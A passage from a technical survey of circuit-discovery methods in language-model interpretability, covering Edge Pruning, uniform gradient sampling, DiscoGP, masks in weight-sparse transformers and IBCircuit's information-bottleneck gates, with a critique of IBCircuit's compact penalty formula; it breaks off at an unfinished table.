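$$\mathcal{L}_s=\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2.$$

Training minimizes this term with respect to the gates and maximizes it with respect to $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. While the circuit is too large, $t-s$ is positive, so $\lambda_1$ grows and strengthens the penalty on open gates. If the circuit becomes too small, $\lambda_1$ falls. In the GPT-2 runs, the target rises from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so training removes edges gradually.

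Training runs usually settle slightly below the target sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a target above 1, although no circuit can leave out more than 100% of the edges. The pressure to remove edges then continues throughout training, so the circuit's final size also depends on when training stops. Adjusting the cutoff afterwards can give an exact size.

The random draws have some effect on the result. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks. The circuits had almost the same size and faithfulness across seeds, but for most pairs, only 50% to 70% of the edges found in at least one circuit were in both. For two circuits of equal size, this means sharing about two thirds to four fifths of their edges. Some edges thus seem essential and others interchangeable, as one would expect in a model with backup heads.

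### Edge Pruning on known circuits and on a large model

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained language model, so Bhaskar and colleagues first tested Edge Pruning on two models with known circuits. They built these models with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into small transformers. One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly with zero as the replacement value.

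The second model needed some tuning because it was easy at first to set the penalty on the gates too low or too high. Training for 6,000 steps, compared with 720 for the first program, eventually solved this. A badly set penalty is easy to spot when the correct circuit is known. That check isn't possible with real trained models, which are also much messier than compiled transformers.

To test the method at scale, they used CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" as true or false. They trained one circuit on prompts with an instruction and another on few-shot prompts, which contained three solved examples. Agreement in the table below is how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

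| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Each circuit contains less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. However, the instruction circuit gives a different answer from the full model on one prompt in ten. Most of this disagreement doesn't show up in the accuracy figures because the circuit gets some prompts right that the full model gets wrong, which partly offsets the prompts that only the circuit gets wrong.

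The two circuits share 653 edges, whereas two random sets of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. The shared edges alone do fairly well on both kinds of prompt, so Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both. That seems right, though the drop from 87.25% to 68.25% on few-shot prompts means a good part of the mechanism lies outside the overlap.

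Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours per circuit. Explaining a circuit is harder than finding it. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region, where one head attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it and a later head appears to combine that value with the one after it. They present this interpretation as a hypothesis.

### Uniform gradient sampling

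Li and Janson tried hard concrete gates on edges and found that many of them were still undecided after 10,000 batches. Their own method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), keeps the idea of random gates but changes how it draws them. Each edge has a number $\theta_k$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the edge belongs in the best circuit. On each draw, the gate $\alpha_k$ is

- exactly 1 with probability $\theta_k-\tfrac12 w$,
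- exactly 0 with probability $1-\theta_k-\tfrac12 w$,
- a uniform random number between 0 and 1 with probability $w=\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$.

An edge with $\theta_k=0.5$ has $w=0.25$, so it is off in 37.5% of draws, on in 37.5%, and in between in the remaining 25%. At $\theta_k=0.9$ it is on in 85.5% of draws, off in 5.5%, and in between in 9%. Fractional draws reduce the probabilities of "on" and "off" by equal amounts, and they become rarer as $\theta_k$ approaches 0 or 1.

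Only the fractional draws update $\theta_k$. They do so with the slope of the loss at the value drawn, and the reason this works is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $\theta_k$ should be the effect of switching the edge from fully off to fully on. That effect is the integral of the slope over all the values in between, and an integral from 0 to 1 is the same as an average over uniform draws:

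$$L(\alpha_k=1)-L(\alpha_k=0)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_k}\,d\alpha_k=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha_k\sim U(0,1)}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_k}\Big].$$

The saturated sigmoid, where EAP estimated a loss of 0.07 instead of 2.49, shows the difference. With a gate on that edge, the logit difference is $5\sigma(6\alpha)$. Its slope with respect to $\alpha$ falls from 7.5 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.07 at $\alpha=1$, and the average slope equals the true loss of 2.49. The slope at a single draw of $\alpha$ can be far from this average, so UGS needs many draws. Li and Janson use batches of 60, made up of five prompts with 12 separate draws of the gates for each.

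A hard concrete gate also averages slopes, but with unequal weights. At $\log\alpha=-3$ and a temperature of 2/3, the slope near a closed gate gets 16 times as much weight as the slope near an open one. The resulting gradient is correct for the smoothed objective, but it does not equal the effect of removing the edge.

EAP-IG also averages gradients along a path, but it blends the whole prompt and leaves the model intact. UGS moves an edge's own gate while many of the other edges are already off, so it accounts for interactions that attribution scores miss.

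The formula is exact when only one edge is fractional, but UGS needs gradients for all edges, so it has many fractional edges at once. Li and Janson assume that these edges interfere little with each other if there are few enough of them. This is optimistic at the start of training, when every $\theta_k$ is about 0.73 and about 6,400 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges are fractional in the first draw. The approximation improves as the $\theta_k$ move toward 0 or 1, because edges with values near either end are rarely fractional. By the end, all but a handful of the $\theta_k$ are close to 0 or 1, so the cutoff of 0.5 hardly matters.

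If a unit in a sampled mask has no open path from the input or no open path to the output, UGS also closes all of its edges before using the mask, because they can no longer contribute. When the replacement values are learned constants, UGS can train them at the same time as the gates.

### Masks over weights and edges together

A circuit of edges shows which heads and MLPs pass information to each other, but each of those units still has all its weights, including those it uses for unrelated tasks. A mask over weights can remove those weights, but it leaves all the edges between units in place. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which learns a mask over edges and a mask over weights for the same circuit.

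Every weight and every edge gets a trainable number $l_i$. DiscoGP adds random noise to it, divides by a temperature $\tau$ and applies a sigmoid to get a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The noise has the same distribution as in the hard concrete gate, but what happens next is different. Instead of stretching and clipping, DiscoGP rounds the score:

$$m_i=\big[\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}-s_i\big]_{\text{detach}}+s_i.$$

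When the model runs, the term in brackets is included, so the two $s_i$ terms cancel and the mask is exactly 0 or 1. "Detach" means the gradient ignores the brackets, which leaves the slope of $s_i$. This is the straight-through estimator again, with random noise added. DiscoGP therefore trains only on real subnetworks, but its gradient has some bias. Hard concrete gates and UGS have correct or nearly correct gradients, but part of their training uses models with half-open gates.

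A mask is on with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, whatever the temperature. DiscoGP's sparsity loss is the average of this probability over all weights plus its average over all edges. Since GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights outside its embeddings and about 32,000 edges, turning on one edge adds over 2,000 times as much to this loss as turning on one weight. The rest of the loss is lower when the circuit gives the full model's answer and when the remainder of the model can't. Removed weights and edges contribute zero, and a final search deletes anything that is no longer connected to the input or the output.

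Yu and colleagues compared the joint masks with masks over weights or edges alone. On IOI, with GPT-2 small, the circuits kept the following shares of the model:

| Masks | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 1.87% | 93.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Edges only | 100% | 19.0% | 2.97% | 100% |
| Both | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% |

Removing 98% of the weights left the graph almost as complicated as before, because nearly every head and MLP kept a few weights. Adding edge masks simplified the graph without reducing accuracy. But on factual questions, such as what the capital of Canada is, the joint circuit still needed 81% of the nodes, though only 2% of the edges.

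Accuracy is a lenient measure here because the circuit only has to rank the right name above the wrong one, regardless of the probabilities it gives them. Yu and colleagues defend using it, arguing that a circuit should do its task but need not copy the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### Masks in weight-sparse transformers

All these methods look for a small circuit in a model that is already trained. Such a circuit may not exist, since ordinary training does not encourage a model to use separate components for separate tasks. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models in which most weights are zero from the start, then used learned masks to find the circuits.

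They trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections. The tasks are 20 simple choices between two ways of continuing a program, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

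The masks cover nodes: individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has a gate, which is a step function of a trainable number $\tau_i$. When the gate is 0, the node's mean activation over the training data replaces its activation at every token position. Training lowers the sum of the task loss and a penalty on circuit size, using a sigmoid's slope in place of the step function's to compute gradients.

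Gao and colleagues' method adds no noise, so it only ever runs the current circuit, whereas DiscoGP's random draws run many different subnetworks. A removed node can still return, because the surrogate slope gives its $\tau_i$ a gradient while the gate is 0. But that gradient depends on the slope of the loss at the closed gate, so it gives only a linear estimate of the effect of restoring the node. Attribution patching has the same weakness, though it estimates effects in the intact model instead of the current circuit.

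For each task, Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15. If this is the usual cross-entropy, it means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. At equal loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary, dense models that were equally good at predicting code. The pruning method was the same for both, so the difference comes from the models. This suggests that small circuits are hard to find in GPT-2 partly because of GPT-2 itself, and that a better mask would not fully solve the problem.

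The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark. In another circuit, the model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the unpruned model did make them. A correct prediction about the unpruned model is better evidence for a circuit than a low loss on the prompts used to find it.

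The masks often left in nodes that had almost no effect, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of work. They would prefer to prune edges directly but chose nodes because the computation is simpler. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, which rules out this approach for the largest models.

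A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights. In sparse models, including one of Gao and colleagues', a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, but this was not true of dense models. If that holds up, a list of which weights are in a circuit would be more informative for a sparse model than for GPT-2, where one weight can play a different part in each of many circuits.

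## Soft selection by adding noise under an information bottleneck

The learned-mask methods described so far mostly penalize the number of open gates. IBCircuit, the soft method of Bian and colleagues, penalizes the amount of information that passes through each gate, which it limits by mixing noise into the component's signal. The idea comes from the information bottleneck, a general theory of compression, through a method for explaining image classifiers.

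### The information-bottleneck objective

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a signal $X$ and an altered version $Z$ of it,

$$I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big].$$

This is zero if $Z$ has the same distribution for every value of $X$, and it grows as $Z$ makes different values of $X$ easier to tell apart. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

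Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of the relevant part of a signal. A recording of speech, for example, holds far more information than a transcript of the words, and someone interested only in the words could discard most of it. Earlier theory required the researcher to choose a measure of distortion in advance, which amounts to deciding by hand what is relevant. Tishby and colleagues use a second variable $Y$ instead, such as the transcript, and look for the $Z$ that minimizes

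$$I(Z;X)-\beta\,I(Z;Y).$$

The first term is the information that $Z$ keeps about the signal, and the second rewards information about the target. At $\beta=0$ the optimal $Z$ keeps no information about the signal, and a larger $\beta$ preserves more detail. Most later work, including both methods below, puts $\beta$ on the first term instead and minimizes $-I(Y;Z)+\beta\,I(X;Z)$, so a larger $\beta$ means more compression.

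In the optimal solution, two values of $X$ tend to share a code if they lead to similar predictions about $Y$, as measured by KL divergence. Tishby and colleagues point out that this measure follows from the objective rather than being assumed. Most circuit methods also use KL divergence to compare the circuit's prediction with the full model's. But computing the exact solution requires the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, which is unknown for a language model's activations, so neural-network versions rely on approximations.

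### Noise as a test of relevance in image models

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, used the bottleneck for attribution, which means finding the parts of an input that a trained model needs for its prediction. They freeze an image classifier's weights, choose one layer, and mix each of its activations $R$ with Gaussian noise:

$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_R,\sigma_R^2).$$

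Each position and channel in the layer has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The noise has the same mean and variance as the activation, estimated from data, because the later layers were trained on inputs in that range.

To explain one image, they start every gate at 0.993, which adds almost no noise. They then take ten steps of gradient descent on the classification loss plus $\beta$ times the information that gets through, running ten copies of the image with different noise at each step. Gates fall where noise barely raises the classification loss, and a heatmap of the remaining information shows which regions matter. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 62% of the highest-scored pixels lay inside the hand-drawn box around the object. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 47%, and random scoring reached 17%.

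A region with zero information is provably unnecessary for the prediction while the noise is present. Schulz and colleagues note that the network may still use that region when there is no noise. They also warn that the bottleneck may discard some copies of an object that appears several times in an image. Circuit researchers face the same two difficulties with backup heads.

Their accuracy figures show why the choice of target matters. ResNet-50 normally classified 76.0% of the test images correctly, but 98.4% with fitted gates. The gated model isn't a better classifier, because the method fits the gates to each image with the target class known, and they learn to mask evidence for other classes with noise. With a $\beta$ ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42.7%. A circuit method that rewarded only the right answer could likewise remove the Negative Name Movers, the heads in GPT-2 small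 that lower the right name's logit. Bian and colleagues avoid this incentive in training by using the full model's output as the target.

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the same mix of signal and noise to a layer of a transformer, then sums the information that remains at each token to score the input words. These scores explain one input at a time, whereas identifying a circuit requires gates on the model's components that stay the same across prompts.

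### Why noise limits information and scaling need not

A simpler gate would multiply a signal by $\lambda$ without adding noise. Suppose a head outputs +1 if the first name in a sentence is the answer and −1 if the second one is, and the two cases are equally likely. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the output becomes ±0.1, and a later layer could recover the original by multiplying by 10.

Layer normalization automatically rescales the input to each attention or MLP layer to a standard size, so shrinking everything in the residual stream by the same factor leaves the layer's normalized input almost unchanged. Shrinking only one signal does reduce its influence, because the later weights are frozen. Even then, the output may not change. In Conmy and colleagues' toy transformer, two heads at half strength produce the same result as two at full strength.

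Information theory gives a more general reason. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, states the data processing inequality, which implies that a compressed representation can't contain more information about the target than the original signal did. Multiplying by any nonzero number loses no information, because division can undo it. The mutual information is therefore the same at $\lambda=0.01$ as at $\lambda=1$, and a penalty on it would not push the gate to close during training.

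Adding noise does destroy information. At $\lambda=0.1$ the head in the example sends $\pm0.1+0.9\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying by ten gives $\pm1+9\,\epsilon$, but the sign is just as hard to recover because the signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged. The best possible guess about the sign is right 54% of the time. At $\lambda=0.5$ it is right 84% of the time, and at $\lambda=0.9$ almost always.

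These figures are for a single number, but a head in GPT-2 small outputs 64. If all 64 carried the same ±1 and each had independent noise, a later layer could average them and get the sign right 81% of the time at $\lambda=0.1$. A low gate therefore blocks less information when a component repeats it across many dimensions.

### IBCircuit's gates

In the node version of IBCircuit, each attention head has one gate, which applies to all prompts:

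$$\hat h_i=\lambda_i h_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i,\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2).$$

Here $h_i$ is the head's normal output, $\hat h_i$ is what the rest of the model receives, and the gate $\lambda_i$ is the sigmoid of a trainable number. The mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ come from the head's activations on the current batch of prompts. GPT-2 small requires training 144 numbers. The MLPs have no gates and work normally.

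In the edge version, each connection has its own gate, and unit $i$ receives

$$\hat h_i=\sum_{j}\big[\lambda_{ji}h_j+(1-\lambda_{ji})\,\epsilon_j\big],$$

where the sum covers the embeddings and all the heads and MLPs in earlier layers. One unit can thus receive a head's output almost clean while another receives mostly noise.

Noise matched to each source separately doesn't fully match the total that a unit receives. The total has the right mean, but its variance can be wrong because the noises are independent, while real outputs are correlated and their sum can vary much more or much less. An input in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 sources, so if most of its edges are nearly closed, the unit may receive a total unlike any it receives in normal use.

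All the gates train together by gradient descent. Apart from the information penalty, the gradient for a head's gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\lambda_i}=(h_i-\epsilon_i)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat h_i}.$$

This has the same form as an attribution-patching score, except that the sign is reversed and noise replaces the counterfactual activation. But IBCircuit recomputes it at every step, in a model where all the other heads are partly noisy. Bian and colleagues call their method holistic because it optimizes the whole circuit at once, as Edge Pruning and other learned masks do.

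### Turning mutual information into a loss

Write $\mathcal{G}$ for the full model's activations, $\mathcal{C}$ for the noisy ones and $Y$ for the full model's output. IBCircuit's objective is then

$$\min\;-I(Y;\mathcal{C})+\beta\,I(\mathcal{G};\mathcal{C}).$$

Neither term is computable exactly, so Bian and colleagues replace each with a bound. For the first, they use

$$I(Y;\mathcal{C})\ge-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y^{(i)}\,\|\,y_c^{(i)}\big)+H\big(y^{(i)}\big)\Big],$$

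where $y^{(i)}$ is the full model's next-token distribution on prompt $i$ and $y_c^{(i)}$ is the noisy model's. The bracket is the cross-entropy, the average penalty for predicting the full model's next token with the noisy model's probabilities. If this is low, the noisy activations must still contain most of what determines the output. The entropy $H(y^{(i)})$ measures the full model's own uncertainty. No gate affects it, so it drops out, and what remains is the same KL divergence that Edge Pruning uses.

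The second term, $I(\mathcal{G};\mathcal{C})$, is the average divergence between the noisy activations on a given prompt and their distribution over all prompts. That overall distribution is unknown, but one can put a simple one, $p(\mathcal{C})$, in its place:

$$I(\mathcal{G};\mathcal{C})\le \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\mathcal{C}\mid\mathcal{G})\,\|\,p(\mathcal{C})\big].$$

Here $q(\mathcal{C}\mid\mathcal{G})$ is the distribution of the noisy activations on one prompt. Replacing the true overall distribution with a substitute increases the average divergence by exactly the divergence between the true distribution and the substitute. Both methods use a Gaussian for $p$, with independent dimensions and the same means and variances as the activations.

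The training loss is therefore the average KL divergence from the full model's output plus $\beta$ times this second bound. Up to a constant, this loss is an upper bound on the true objective.

### The price of an open gate

The second bound has a simple formula. Take one dimension of one head on a fixed prompt, so that the noise is the only source of randomness. The noisy activation has mean $\lambda h+(1-\lambda)\mu$ and standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\sigma$, while the reference distribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The KL divergence between two Gaussians $Q$ and $P$ is

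$$\ln\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q}+\frac{\sigma_Q^2+(\mu_Q-\mu_P)^2}{2\sigma_P^2}-\frac12,$$

and inserting these values gives

$$-\ln(1-\lambda)+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2-1}{2}+\frac{\lambda^2(h-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Bian and colleagues derive the same expression. Only the last term depends on the prompt. Since $(h-\mu)^2$ averages $\sigma^2$ by definition, the average price of a gate is

$$c(\lambda)=-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda+\lambda^2.$$

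If the activation itself follows a Gaussian distribution, the exact mutual information is $\tfrac12\ln\big(1+\lambda^2/(1-\lambda)^2\big)$, which allows a comparison. Both columns are in nats per dimension:

| Gate $\lambda$ | Price $c(\lambda)$ | Exact mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 2.21 | 2.20 |

The penalty is higher because the mixture varies less than the reference distribution. Its variance is $(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2)\,\sigma^2$, which is half of $\sigma^2$ at $\lambda=0.5$. The mixture therefore doesn't keep the signal's normal spread, even though keeping it was one reason for matching the noise. Schulz and colleagues mention a mismatch in variance and attribute it to their gates depending on the image, but it also occurs with fixed gates like those in IBCircuit.

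Treating the dimensions as independent inflates the information penalty further. If 64 dimensions all repeat one ±1 signal, the total penalty at $\lambda=0.1$ is 0.98 nats, although a signal with two equally likely values contains only 0.69 nats. Such overestimates are safe for Schulz and colleagues, who want to guarantee that a region with zero information is unnecessary. They are less suitable for ranking heads, because a head that repeats the same information across dimensions receives a larger penalty than one that sends it once.

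The shape of $c(\lambda)$ also helps explain why IBCircuit's gates end up as fractions. Near zero, the penalty is about $1.5\lambda^2$, so a gate at 0.01 adds almost nothing, and closing it further would make little difference. Near 1, the penalty grows without limit, and raising a gate from 0.9 to 0.99 adds more than raising it from 0 to 0.9. Gates for useful components therefore stop short of fully open and those for useless components stop short of fully closed, so a cutoff is needed to separate them.

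Noise can also change what happens to redundant components. Suppose two heads send the same ±1 signal and a later unit adds them. If a closed head were replaced by its mean, which is zero here, one open head would be enough to determine the sign, so a hard mask could drop the other. If the closed head is replaced by noise instead, that noise enters the sum, and the sign is readable only 84% of the time even when the first head is fully open, which makes the information penalty infinite. Setting both gates to 0.41 gives the same 84% with a total penalty of 0.58 nats. In this case training would keep both heads with equal gates, which describes the mechanism better than an arbitrary choice of one. Whether this happens depends on how later layers combine the signals, and the discarded copies in Schulz and colleagues' images show that it doesn't always.

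### A guarantee with a gap

Bian and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to trust the result. Let $\mathcal{G}_s$ be any part of the model's activations that is independent of the output, and let $\hat{\mathcal{G}}$ be all the noisy activations. If one forms the circuit by dropping the noisiest part of $\hat{\mathcal{G}}$, then

$$I(\mathcal{G}_s;\mathcal{C})\le I(\mathcal{G};\hat{\mathcal{G}})-I(Y;\hat{\mathcal{G}}).$$

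The right-hand side is the bottleneck objective with a coefficient of 1, so lowering it limits how much irrelevant information the circuit can hold. The argument takes two steps. Whatever the circuit reveals about $\mathcal{G}_s$ and $Y$ together can't exceed what it reveals about the whole model. And because $\mathcal{G}_s$ and $Y$ are independent, the information about the two of them is at least the sum of the information about each. The proof follows the one that Yu (2021), in *Improving Subgraph Recognition with Variational Graph Information Bottleneck*, gave for picking out the important part of a graph. (This is a different Yu from the one who introduced DiscoGP.)

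The inequality holds only for the noisy activations. In the finished circuit, a head with a gate of 0.6 runs at full strength without noise, so it can pass on more information than the bound allows. The bound also doesn't establish whether the circuit still works after the other heads are removed.

### The compact formula does not follow

After deriving the price for a single component, Bian and colleagues average it over $n$ terms and condense the result into

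$$-\frac{\log A}{n}+\frac{A^2+B^2-1}{2n},\qquad A=-\sum_{i=1}^n(1-\lambda_i),\qquad B=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lambda_i(h_i-\mu_i)}{\sigma_i}.$$

This is the penalty as it appears in the main text, and it can't be right. Every $\lambda_i$ is below 1, so $A$ is always negative and has no real logarithm. Removing the minus sign doesn't repair the formula, for three reasons:

- The derivation calls for the sum of the logarithms of $1-\lambda_i$, and the formula has the logarithm of their sum.
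- The sums of squares, $\sum(1-\lambda_i)^2$ and $\sum\lambda_i^2(h_i-\mu_i)^2/\sigma_i^2$, have become squared sums. In $B$, positive and negative deviations can then cancel.
- The derivation subtracts 1 for each of the $n$ terms, and the formula subtracts it only once.

Even the meaning of $n$ changes, from the number of components in the main text to the number of data points in the appendix.

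These changes reverse the effect of the penalty. The next table sets all 144 heads of GPT-2 small to the same gate and assumes that their activations are uncorrelated:

| Gate on every head | Average price per component | Compact formula, minus sign removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 18.09 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |

The per-component penalty is lowest when every gate is closed, whereas the compact formula is lowest when the gates are almost fully open. Minimizing the compact formula would therefore remove noise instead of information. Correlations between the heads would shift its minimum, but if all gates are equal, the minimum would never occur at a gate value much below 0.5.

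A similar formula does make sense elsewhere. Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, train networks on graphs such as molecules and use the penalty

$$-\tfrac12\log A+\frac{A}{2n}+\frac{B^2}{2n},\qquad A=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_i)^2,$$

with nearly the same $B$. Here $A$ is a sum of squares and never negative. Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence for the sum of all the noisy node signals when they share one mean and variance. Squaring the whole sum in $B$ is then correct, because the network can add its nodes into a single vector before making a prediction. The heads of a transformer don't meet in one final sum in this way, since later heads and MLPs read them separately. The resemblance suggests that IBCircuit's compact formula is a miscopied relative of this one, though that is only a guess.

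The error may be confined to the write-up. Bian and colleagues report that a larger penalty coefficient gave a smaller average gate, as the per-component derivation predicts. The table shows the opposite for the compact formula, so their experiments probably used something closer to the correct expression. Readers can't tell from the paper alone which expression the released code computes, so anyone who builds on the method should check the code and otherwise start from the per-component derivation.

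### Training settings and the two loss terms

For circuits of heads, Bian and colleagues train the gates for 1,300 epochs with the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.05 and a coefficient of 1 on the information penalty. For circuits of edges, they train for 3,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, after 200 warm-up steps, with coefficients between 0.01 and 1. They state the theoretical guarantee for a coefficient of 1, so it covers only some of the edge circuits.

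They also chose higher coefficients when they wanted circuits with fewer edges. So although a single run ranks all the components, getting good results at different circuit sizes required different settings.

A coefficient of 1 is also hard to transfer to another model or implementation, because its effect depends on whether one sums or averages the penalty over dimensions. Schulz and colleagues sum it over every position and channel and find the result several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. They therefore set $\beta$ inversely proportional to the number of values, and their best setting was 10 divided by that number. Bian and colleagues write their formulas as if each component's activation were a single number, so the formulas do not specify the scale for a head with 64 dimensions.

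The IBCircuit paper tests what each part of the loss contributes by training without the KL term, then without the information term, and comparing how well each version recovers the hand-found circuit for IOI. It reports that removing the information term made the results slightly worse and removing the KL term made them much worse, but it gives no numbers for either difference.

The second result is expected from the formula. The average penalty $c(\lambda)$ is the same function for every head, because the noise matches each head's own variance. On its own, the penalty pushes all the gates towards zero in the same way and barely distinguishes useful heads from useless ones.

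The small loss from dropping the information term is more surprising, because the method is named after the information bottleneck. With only the KL term, the ideal solution is to open every gate fully, since a model without noise matches itself perfectly. The order of the gates must then come from how strongly training pushes each one open before training ends. This order was nearly as good, which suggests that most of the useful ranking comes from testing the heads under noise and that the penalty only refines it. However, the comparison measures agreement with a circuit found by hand, and the penalty might matter more if the new circuits were judged on faithfulness. Bian and colleagues also ran versions with hard concrete gates and with a different penalty, which are more relevant to the choice between soft and hard selection.

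### Whether the method needs corrupted prompts

Bian and colleagues say a main advantage of their method is that it doesn't need corrupted prompts, their term for counterfactual ones. In their abstract, they say the framework works on any task "without tediously corrupted activation design", and in their summary for lay readers, they add that this makes circuit discovery faster and more accurate.

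The claim holds for training, which needs only ordinary task prompts, the full model's outputs on them, and the mean and variance of each component's activations. But other methods can also work without counterfactual prompts. Gao and colleagues' pruning uses mean activations and Li and Janson's method uses learned constants, so neither needs matched pairs of prompts.

The method still requires carefully chosen prompts. Suppose "Mary" were the right answer in every IOI prompt in a batch. A head that copies the name to the output would then produce nearly the same activation each time, and the matched noise would have that activation as its mean and very little variance. Closing the head's gate would leave "Mary" intact, so the head would look unnecessary. The name has to vary within the batch for the noise to remove it. Varied prompts therefore serve part of the purpose that counterfactual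 prompts serve in other methods. Anything that all the prompts have in common stays in the mean, so the noise can't remove it and the penalty doesn't count it.

The evaluation still uses corrupted prompts, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. To test a finished circuit, Bian and colleagues give the excluded components activations chosen at random from corrupted prompts. For IOI they build these prompts by replacing both names with arbitrary ones, and for Greater-Than they use the usual start year ending in 01. This makes the circuits comparable with earlier work.

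It also means that training and evaluation test the same component differently. For example, a head might signal where in the sentence the second name appears. If the position varies between the training prompts, noise destroys this signal, so training favors keeping the gate open. In evaluation, the head may be unnecessary, because an activation from a corrupted sentence with different names in the same places can carry the same signal. A randomly chosen corrupted prompt preserves the signal only when the two sentences have the same structure. Gates learned under noise therefore indicate only indirectly which heads matter in evaluation, and a low score could result from a poor ranking of the heads or simply from the change of replacement value.

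## Sparsity penalties, trade-off parameters and the step to a binary circuit

The full model reproduces its own output perfectly, so a faithfulness loss alone can be minimized without removing any components. Every method therefore needs a second rule that penalizes keeping components or limits their number. The choice of rule affects which components are kept when several do the same job, and how close the gates end up to 0 or 1. It also determines whether one training run can produce circuits of different sizes or each size needs its own run.

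### What each method counts as size

The simplest sparsity penalty is proportional to the expected number of open gates. Louizos and colleagues use this penalty with hard concrete gates. An open gate counts the same whether it is fully or barely open.

ACDC's threshold $\tau$ acts as the same kind of penalty, but without any training. Li and Janson note this parallel and add that ACDC tends to need a higher value than their own method, UGS, to reach the same circuit size, which they attribute to ACDC's coarser search.

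UGS does not give every edge the same price. Li and Janson want circuits that pass through few heads and MLPs as well as few edges, because they expect researchers to combine the circuits for many tasks eventually, and circuits with fewer units should interact in simpler ways. One more edge costs

$$p\,\Big(1+\gamma\big[\operatorname{sech}^2(2f_1)+\operatorname{sech}^2(2f_2)\big]\Big),$$

where $p$ is the basic price, $\gamma$ is usually 0.5, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the expected shares of edges in the circuit at the two units that the edge joins. The function $\operatorname{sech}^2$ falls from 1 for a unit with no edges in the circuit to 0.07 for a unit with all of them. Li and Janson describe the surcharge as at most 50%, but the formula applies it at both ends, so an edge between two unused units can cost twice the basic price.

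Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, uses a target sparsity $t$ instead of a price. If the current sparsity is $s$ and the graph has $N$ edges, removing one edge lowers the Lagrangian penalty by about

$$\frac{\lambda_1+2\lambda_2(t-s)}{N}.$$

This also penalizes each edge, but training adjusts the penalty through the multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ until the circuit is about the target size. A target transfers more easily between models, because 99% sparsity removes the same fraction of edges in any model, whereas a fixed penalty of 0.001 may remove nearly everything in one model and very little in another. But the target is set without regard to how many edges a task needs, so an easy task and a hard one get circuits of the same size with very different faithfulness.

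IBCircuit (Bian et al.) penalizes the information that passes through each gate, which depends on how far the gate is open. Attribution methods such as EAP have no penalty, and the researcher chooses the number of edges.

| Method | What limits the circuit | Setting that controls size | New run for each size? |
|---|---|---|---|
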